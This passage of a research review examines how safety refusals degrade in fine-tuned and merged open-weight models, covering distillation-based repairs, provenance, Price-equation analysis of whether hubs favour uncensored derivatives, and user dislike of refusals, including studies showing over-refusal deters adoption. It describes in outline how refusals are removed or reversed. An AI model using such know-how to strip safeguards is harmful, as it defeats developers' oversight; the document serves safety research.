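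Another case suggests that refusals can recover while other trained values don't. Fine-tuning a model on 1,035 loan decisions raised the share of tests in which it justified its answers with attributes such as sex or religion from 66.7% to 95.8%. After Seth and colleagues repaired the weights and steered the model's activations while it ran, it refused 97.5% of generic harmful requests, compared with 91.5% originally. But it still cited those attributes in 83.3% of tests, which a check of refusals alone would have missed.

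### Safety from pre-training

Most safety training comes after pretraining and uses far less data, which may be why later fine-tuning weakens its effects so easily. Safety pretraining instead changes the text a model learns from during pretraining. For SafeLM-1.7B, researchers rewrote moderately unsafe web pages as safer text with more context, and turned the worst ones into refusal dialogues and educational articles. Safety pretraining is expensive, so Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, investigated whether distillation could make other models' safety equally durable.

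In their method, the student writes a response to a prompt and the teacher, SafeLM, gives its own probabilities for each next token. If p is the student's set of probabilities at a given position and q is the teacher's, training reduces

loss = sum over positions of KL(p ‖ q)

The teacher corrects the student on text the student itself writes. The researchers called this on-policy distillation and compared it with the more usual off-policy distillation, in which the teacher writes the text. They combined the loss with ordinary instruction training to keep the student useful.

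All the models in the next table received the same conventional safety training. The researchers then fine-tuned each one once on school mathematics and measured the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over four benchmarks. General ability is the average accuracy on four tests before that fine-tuning.

| Model | Safety method | Before fine-tuning | After | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
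| SafeLM-1.7B | Safety pretraining | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Conventional training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Off-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | On-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Conventional training only | 0.6% | 18.7% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | On-policy distillation from SafeLM | 1.7% | 11.6% | 51.1% |
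| Llama-3-8B | Conventional training only | 0.5% | 16.7% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | On-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.4% | 11.9% | 54.5% |

The two distilled versions of SmolLM2 were almost equally safe before the mathematics training, but afterward one was three times as likely as the other to comply with harmful requests. A refusal test on a new release therefore doesn't show how much safety its derivatives will keep. To find out, the developer would have to fine-tune the release and test it again.

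SafeLM's own result may make safety pretraining look more effective than it is. The model scored 26.6% on a knowledge test where guessing would give 25%, so it may sometimes fail to give harmful help because it lacks the ability. Weak ability doesn't explain the students' durability, however, since they scored about as well as or better than conventionally trained models.

The protection weakened quickly when the later data included harmful examples. With 10% harmful examples mixed into the mathematics data, attacks on a separate benchmark succeeded 51.0% of the time against the distilled SmolLM2 and 57.4% against the conventional one. At 20% and above, the two models had about the same attack success rates. Attacks on SafeLM itself succeeded much less often, at 23.2% with 20% harmful data and 40.8% with 40%. Because only one teacher was available, Shang and colleagues couldn't test whether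 a more capable safety-pretrained model would be as resistant.

### No test with a second maker

In their main experiments, none of these four teams fine-tunes a repaired model again as a different developer might. Shang and colleagues fine-tune each protected model once and leave continual tuning, merging and quantization to future work. Wang and colleagues present SafeGene as a remedy for models that developers keep updating, but they apply it to four separate fine-tunes of each release, not to successive ones. The NICT researchers add their patch after all training is finished. Seth and colleagues leave open whether repairs survive repeated fine-tuning and whether their advice applies to a model from an unknown developer without training records. Other researchers have fine-tuned models several times in succession, but in each case a single team controlled every step.

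A useful experiment would give several independent makers a derivative repaired with a patch and an unrepaired copy, let them fine-tune both on their own data, and then test all the resulting models on harmful and harmless requests. It should also test a version with the patch reapplied after fine-tuning. If the patch still works when applied after several generations, only the last maker needs to apply it, and the survival of earlier repairs would matter less.

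### Makers who don't want a repair

The main objection to all these methods is that downstream developers can decline or undo them. Nobody has to attach an adapter or use a constrained training method, and anyone with the weights can fine-tune on harmful data. Publishing a repair may also help people remove refusals, because reversing the sign of the NICT patch would weaken refusals. The NICT researchers therefore plan a staged release of their adapters.

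Harmless training data alone can cause large losses of safety, which is good evidence for the usual reply that many makers of derivatives lose it by accident. The reply also assumes that these makers would accept an easy repair, which is a guess. They might accept a patch that takes seconds to apply and leaves their model's skills intact, but probably not one that makes a medical assistant decline ordinary questions about drugs. Over-refusal therefore reduces safety as well as convenience, because it gives makers a reason to reject the repair.

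A more promising defense against deliberate removal of refusals is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. Shang and colleagues tested this with a teacher whose developers had removed hazardous biology from its pre-training data. They distilled the teacher's lack of this knowledge into Zephyr-7B. Later training on mathematics raised the model's accuracy on a hazardous-biology test only from 31.3% to 32.0%, compared with a rise from 28.1% to 36.3% with a conventional unlearning method. However, the distilled model had less general ability (51.4% against 56.9%), and training on mathematics is a milder test than a determined attempt to teach the biology back. This approach also can't protect against harms that require no special knowledge, such as harassment.

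### Provenance and testing

A developer can't choose the right repair without knowing which models a derivative descends from. Two derivatives in the NICT audit, for instance, may never have had refusals to restore. Long chains of modification also make it harder to tell who is accountable, as Casper and colleagues warned.

Model hubs could compare an upload's weights with those of its declared parent and ask for a correction when the two don't match. Each model's record should name the exact version of the parent, including whether it was pretrained or instruction-tuned, and list every adapter merged into the model.

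Documentation would have to improve a great deal. The NICT researchers checked 1,286 preselected model cards for small models and found that only 65, about 5%, described the task, the training method, the dataset and some safety-related aim or measure. They also found that safety notes on the cards did not reliably indicate how a model would respond to the patch. Before a high-stakes release, they recommend measuring the model's safety with and without the patch, and preferably over-refusal and general ability too.

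Developers could make this easier by publishing the original model's scores with the prompts, settings and judge, so that people who build derivatives can repeat the test. They could also report how the scores change after a few standard fine-tunes, and include a tested repair adapter with the release. Seth and colleagues' quickest repairs require compatible reference models, which the original developer is well placed to provide.

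Hubs don't need to test every model, only the most downloaded ones. Wallstreetcn reported that 1.5% of models receive 99.2% of downloads, which would be about 48,000 of the 3.2 million models on Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues estimated that each installation takes ten minutes, so loading all 48,000 would take about 11 months on one machine or one month on 11 machines. Running the tests would take more time, but many of these models are not chat models and wouldn't need a refusal test.

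## Whether model hubs favor derivatives that refuse less

Restoring refusal in one derivative makes little difference to a model hub if most people build on another that refuses less. Average refusal among derivatives can fall because derivatives refuse less than the models they were built from, or because people build more derivatives from models that refuse less. The experiments on fine-tuning and merging concern the first effect. The second resembles natural selection, and the Price equation from evolutionary biology separates the two.

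### The Price equation

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes the equation, named after George Price, in this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ)

Applied to refusals, the terms mean the following:

- zᵢ is the refusal rate of parent i, from 0 to 1.
- wᵢ is the number of children parent i has, divided by the average number per parent. Models without children count too, with wᵢ = 0.
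- Δzᵢ is the average refusal rate of parent i's children minus its own.
- Δz̄ is the average refusal rate of all the children minus that of all the parents.
- E is an average over all the parents.
- Cov is the covariance, E(wᵢzᵢ) − E(wᵢ)E(zᵢ). It is negative when models that refuse less tend to have more children.

The covariance measures selection. The other term measures transmission, which is how children differ from their parents, and it gives more weight to parents with many children.

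Suppose a hub has 90 models with a refusal rate of 0.9 and two children each, and ten models with a refusal rate of 0.1 and five children each. The parents' average refusal rate is 0.82. If every child refuses at the same rate as its parent, the next generation has 180 models at 0.9 and 50 at 0.1, so its average is 167/230, or about 0.726. The average falls by 0.094 only because the models that refuse less have more children.

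| Number of children | Change from parent to child | Selection | Transmission | Children's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or five | None | −0.094 | 0 | 0.726 |
| Equal for all | Each refuses 0.094 less | 0 | −0.094 | 0.726 |
| Two or five | Each refuses 0.05 less | −0.094 | −0.05 | 0.676 |
| Two or five | Each refuses 0.094 more | −0.094 | +0.094 | 0.820 |

A researcher who measured only the two averages couldn't tell the first two rows apart and would miss the selection in the last row. License drift is mostly evidence about transmission, because Laufer and colleagues measured how children differ from their parents, not whether openly licensed models have more children.

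Selection also needs variation to work on. Gardner shows that the covariance equals the variance in the trait multiplied by the slope of the straight line that best relates wᵢ to zᵢ. If only 0.4% of the models refused little, which is roughly the share of the whole hub that Sokhansanj's uncensored repositories made up, the same advantage of five children to two would lower the average by only about 0.005 in one generation. The effect would grow as permissive models became more common. (The share among chat models alone is probably higher than 0.4%.)

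The equation assigns each child to one parent, so a researcher would have to divide a merged model among its parents, for instance by counting a merge of two models as half a child of each. The equation also leaves out new original releases, because they have no parent. A hub could therefore become more cautious overall because developers release new models that refuse more often, even while selection favors permissive derivatives of the old ones.

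The equation is an accounting identity and doesn't identify causes. A negative covariance would mean that models that refuse less tended to have more direct derivatives, but the people who built on those models might have chosen them for their writing style or size.

### How users react to refusals

Model hubs plausibly favor derivatives that refuse less, partly because people dislike being refused. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyzed almost 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people see two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, compared with 36% for normal answers. When a model refused and its opponent answered normally, the refusal won 4% of the time. Refusals for technical reasons, such as lacking current data, won 16% of the time overall.

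The penalty for refusing was smaller when the prompt was clearly harmful and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the request. Two user studies also suggest that wording matters. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial answers the least negative. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), explaining an infrequent refusal raised satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91. Some of the demand for models that refuse less may therefore come from users who want more polite refusals.

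Voting takes little effort, so votes may not predict what people do. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) examined whether people stop talking to a model after it refuses. Models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse one prompt and answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this variation in two public collections of chat logs to estimate how a refusal changed the chance that the user would send another message. Among the 13 combinations of model and user sample with precise estimates, a refusal lowered that chance by about 3 to 17 percentage points in seven and had no clear effect in six.

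The result also depends on which users are sampled. For the same version of GPT-4o, a refusal lowered the result by 7.6 points in one sample of users and 2.9 in another. In one sample for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 78% of the non-empty messages sent after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. Users who keep trying may be especially likely to look for an uncensored model later, but the measure counts them as staying.

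Refusals can also affect which model people choose. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, estimated from similar voting data that stricter moderation of proprietary models lets lower-quality open models compete for risky prompts. This is evidence of demand for permissive models, but the study compares proprietary models with open ones, not derivatives of the same open model. None of these studies includes data on how makers of derivatives choose a parent model. Someone choosing a model to fine-tune for customer service may care more about accuracy and memory requirements than about refusals.

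### Requests and rankings on the hub

Some publishers choose which models to repackage based on user demand or uncensored labels. According to 10a Labs, the largest publisher of compressed uncensored models has a request system with about 3,000 discussions, and the second-largest picked models whose names or metadata contained keywords associated with uncensoring. The second publisher selected for the label itself, which is stronger evidence than a general liking for permissive models. The requests are harder to interpret because 10a Labs doesn't report how many were for uncensored models.

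The company also estimates that 80% of the largest publisher's output is uncensored, and 74% of the second largest's. These estimates may be unreliable, because the company gives 6% for another account when its own counts (364 uncensored copies among more than 26,000 models) work out to about 1.4%.

People who want a permissive model can consult the Uncensored General Intelligence (UGI) leaderboard, which the Hugging Face user DontPlanToEnd maintains. It tests models on undisclosed questions about sensitive or controversial subjects. It reports an overall score for what a model knows about these subjects and a separate score, W/10, for its willingness to answer. The leaderboard had 746 likes on DontPlanToEnd's profile in April 2025 and about 1,810 in June 2026. Likes accumulate, so the rise shows continuing interest but not necessarily faster growth.

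A high UGI rank can reflect ability as well as permissiveness. In *Intelligent vs Uncensored*, Animus777 asked which of the two explained a high rank. The maintainer replied that nearly all the questions focused on uncensored content, which made raw intelligence hard to rank separately.

Another user's *UGI Index* gives willingness more influence:

index = (3 × UGI + 2 × general intelligence + writing) × W/10

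The index multiplies a model's combined quality score by its willingness score, so a model with 60 for quality and 9 for willingness gets 540, while a better model with 100 for quality and 5 for willingness gets 500. If makers chose parents by this index, they would often pass over a more capable model because it refuses more.

Other advice treats refusal as one consideration among several. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Top 5 models i can run with my hardware?*, whose title includes the request "No AI lobotomization", one commenter recommends the UGI leaderboard only as a filter for refusals, and also advises checking the parent model's capability and testing candidates on one's own machine. Olga, in *UGI Leaderboard on LLM Explorer*, reports that the operators of a model directory added the ranking after noticing more queries for uncensored models, but gives no figures.

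General rankings could also favor permissive models, even if nobody uses them to look for one. Chatbot Arena ranks models by votes like those Pasch analyzed, so a model that refuses many prompts loses comparisons it might otherwise have won. Rankings scored by other models may penalize refusals less. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that automated judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favorably than people did. Makers may therefore have less reason to reduce refusals if they compare models using automated judges rather than human votes. There is no evidence here that a higher rank in either kind of ranking led to more derivatives.

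### Convenience, popular families and the need for refusals

An uncensored model can spread because it is easy to use. 10a Labs found that 499 of the 1,643 applications it identified on GitHub (30%) use the Dolphin family. It attributes this mainly to Dolphin's default place in the library of Ollama, a program for running models locally, which lets developers add Dolphin with a single command. Ollama appears in the documentation of 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in 14%. The number of new applications began to accelerate in mid-2025, months before the surge in newly made uncensored models. That timing fits easier installation better than a growing supply of models.

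The popularity of the original release also matters. Chinese models were the base for 1% of new uncensored models in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, mostly because of Qwen. 10a Labs concludes that makers chose Qwen because it was already widely used. Uncensored versions of Qwen may have many copies for the same reason, since people whose software and hardware are already set up for Qwen can run them with little extra work.

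Many users also have reasons to want refusals. A company that offers a chatbot to customers or children would risk complaints and legal trouble if the chatbot answered everything. The most downloaded model in the data Laufer and colleagues collected detects explicit images, and they suggest people may use it for content moderation. That is evidence of demand for moderation but not specifically for refusals, because an organization could pair a permissive chat model with a separate filter instead of relying on refusals inherited from the parent model.

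Discussions on Hugging Face suggest that refusal is a minor concern for most people who post there. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) classified 662 threads about 38 widely discussed models. Only four concerned bias or moderation, while 137 concerned access and licensing and 121 concerned running the models. But the sample consists mostly of developers' own releases, and people who dislike a model's refusals may download another version and comment there. The study also excluded models whose discussions were mainly political, including R1-1776, which was made to remove censorship. The low count is therefore good evidence about the priorities of people using mainstream releases, but weak evidence about those who choose uncensored ones.

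### How one successful ancestor can imitate selection

A trait can become common because one model that happens to have it becomes popular. In the example above, the ten permissive models had five children each. Suppose instead that nine of them have two children each, like the refusing models, and the tenth has 32. The total is still 50, so the covariance remains −0.094 and average refusal falls to 0.73 as before. But permissiveness gave nine of the ten no advantage, and the tenth might have succeeded because a popular program installed it by default.

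Biologists call this kind of change a founder effect. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) found the pattern in a different trait, the ability to handle both images and text, using parent-child records compiled by Laufer and colleagues. Models with this ability were rare in the major open language families until late 2024 and then spread quickly. They spread mainly through fine-tuning of models that already had the ability, which were the parents of 94.5% of the image-text fine-tunes. Only 50 of 22,928 fine-tunes of text models (0.218%) handled images.

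Three of those parents accounted for 48.9% of fine-tuning links between image-text models, and one of them, the document-reading model Donut, accounted for 28.2%. These shares are approximate because the total number of links is about 1,480 when calculated from the table of leading parents but 1,005 in the text, and because some apparent founders may have undeclared ancestors.

To measure this concentration, Cebrian calculates an effective number of parents:

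effective number = 1 / Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is the share of all the children that parent i produced. Ten parents with five children each have an effective number of 10. One with 32 children and nine with two have an effective number of about 2.4. The covariance is the same in both cases, so a study of refusals should report the effective number alongside it.

Adding image processing to a model usually takes substantial engineering, but a maker can now remove refusals with a single command, and more than 1,000 producers have published models without them. A single founder is therefore less likely to explain the whole pattern for refusal, and researchers have many separate cases to examine. If permissive versions had more derivatives than similar refusing versions across many model families, an accident in one lineage couldn't explain the difference.

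### What 2.4 copies per model would have to be compared with

10a Labs reports an average of 2.4 compressed copies per uncensored original but gives no corresponding figure for models that refuse, so the average alone doesn't show whether repackagers favor uncensored models. They would favor uncensored models if comparable refusing models averaged 1.2 copies, but would favor refusing models if those averaged five.

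It is hard to choose a fair comparison group. Most models on the hub have few users, so an average over all of them would make almost any group of usable chat models look successful. Comparison with a famous release would make the same group look unsuccessful. IBM's Granite 3.1 has 13 quantized versions among its direct children, far more than 2.4, but IBM's name and publicity may explain the difference.

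The number of compressed copies is also a poor measure of how a trait passes to later generations because, as Horwitz and colleagues found, developers almost never build other models from quantized ones. A repackager who strongly preferred uncensored models could upload many compressed copies of them with almost no effect on the next generation of fine-tunes. Fine-tuned children, merges and compressed copies therefore need separate counts. Downloads also need their own count because they measure how much people use a model rather than how often they build on it.

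### A matched comparison

A fair test would pair each permissive derivative with a refusing one that is otherwise as similar as possible. Both models would come from the same original release, have the same size and similar general ability, and be published at about the same time and in the same formats. Their makers would have similar numbers of followers. Researchers would then count each model's fine-tuned children, merges, copies and downloads over the same period, such as the first six months, and include models that had none.

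Researchers would have to test whether each model refuses, since some models with "abliterated" in their names still do. The tests should include both harmful and harmless requests. If makers of derivatives prefer models that answer more harmless questions but don't care how those models handle harmful ones, developers could meet that preference by reducing over-refusal. Researchers should also run the tests with and without a system prompt that encourages the model to answer, as the maintainer of the UGI leaderboard planned to do in *Next Leaderboard Update Plans*.

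Matching can greatly change the answer. In Kireyev's chat data for the Koala model, people were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. When he accounted for what they had asked, the difference shrank to about 3 points and was no longer statistically clear. Models refuse risky prompts more often, and people who send such prompts are less likely to continue whatever the reply. On a hub, makers tend to uncensor models that are already popular, so in an unmatched comparison, popularity that came from the original release could look like an effect of removing refusals.

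One simple analysis would count the pairs in which the permissive model has more children. A model with 32 children would then decide only one pair. If permissive models had more children in 60% of untied pairs, researchers would need about 194 independent untied pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many models have no children, so ties would be common and the initial sample would have to be much larger. The work is still manageable. Installing the 388 models in 194 pairs would take less than three days on one machine at the ten minutes per model that Lin and colleagues estimated, though testing them would take longer.

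Matching can't remove every difference, because a permissive model may also write better dialogue or have a more active maker. A maker could reduce this problem by publishing two versions of the same new fine-tune at the same time, but one of them would be a new model that complies with harmful requests. A safer experiment would use two versions that refuse harmful requests equally often and differ only in how many harmless ones they decline. It would test whether over-refusal reduces the number of descendants a model has, but not whether compliance with harmful requests increases it.

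None of the censuses and studies above makes the matched comparison. The family records that Laufer and colleagues published would be a practical starting point, but researchers would first need to test the models and identify some of the missing parent models.
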